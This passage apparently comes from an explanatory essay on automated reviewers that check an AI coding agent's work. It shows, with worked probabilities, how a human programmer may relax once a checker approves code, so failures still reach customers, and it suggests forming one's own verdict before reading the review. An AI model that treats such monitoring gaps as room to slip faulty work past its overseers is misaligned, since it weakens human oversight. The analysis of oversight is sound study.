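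Users also chose their own approval mode, so to measure the effect of the check itself, Anthropic would have to assign modes at random and count harm in all sessions or a random sample of them. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Relying on the checker

An automated checker can make its user less careful. Suppose the web shop's programmer catches 80% of failures, and an automated reviewer independently catches 50%. Together they catch 90%. If she relaxes and catches only 60%, together they catch 80%, the same share she used to catch alone. The reviewer has then saved her time but hasn't reduced the number of failures that reach customers.

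It is reasonable for a programmer to check less after a good review, because code that has passed one is less likely to be faulty. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and the reviewer never rejects sound work, the share of faulty jobs falls from 20% before review to 11% among those that pass. In Lijo's model, the programmer's best checking time then falls from 28 minutes to about 19. But she may cut it much further, because she sees every approval but not the faults the reviewer missed.

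None of these trials of automated review measured whether programmers read code less carefully after a machine has approved it. The laboratory research on alarms and decision aids suggests they might, although in the 2024 workplace trial, reviewers who saw AI-written fixes spent longer on the code.

A programmer might check more effectively if she tested the refund and wrote down her own verdict before opening the automated review, much as some of Buçinca and colleagues' participants made their own choice before seeing the AI's. Over several jobs, she would also learn how often she and the reviewer each find problems the other missed.
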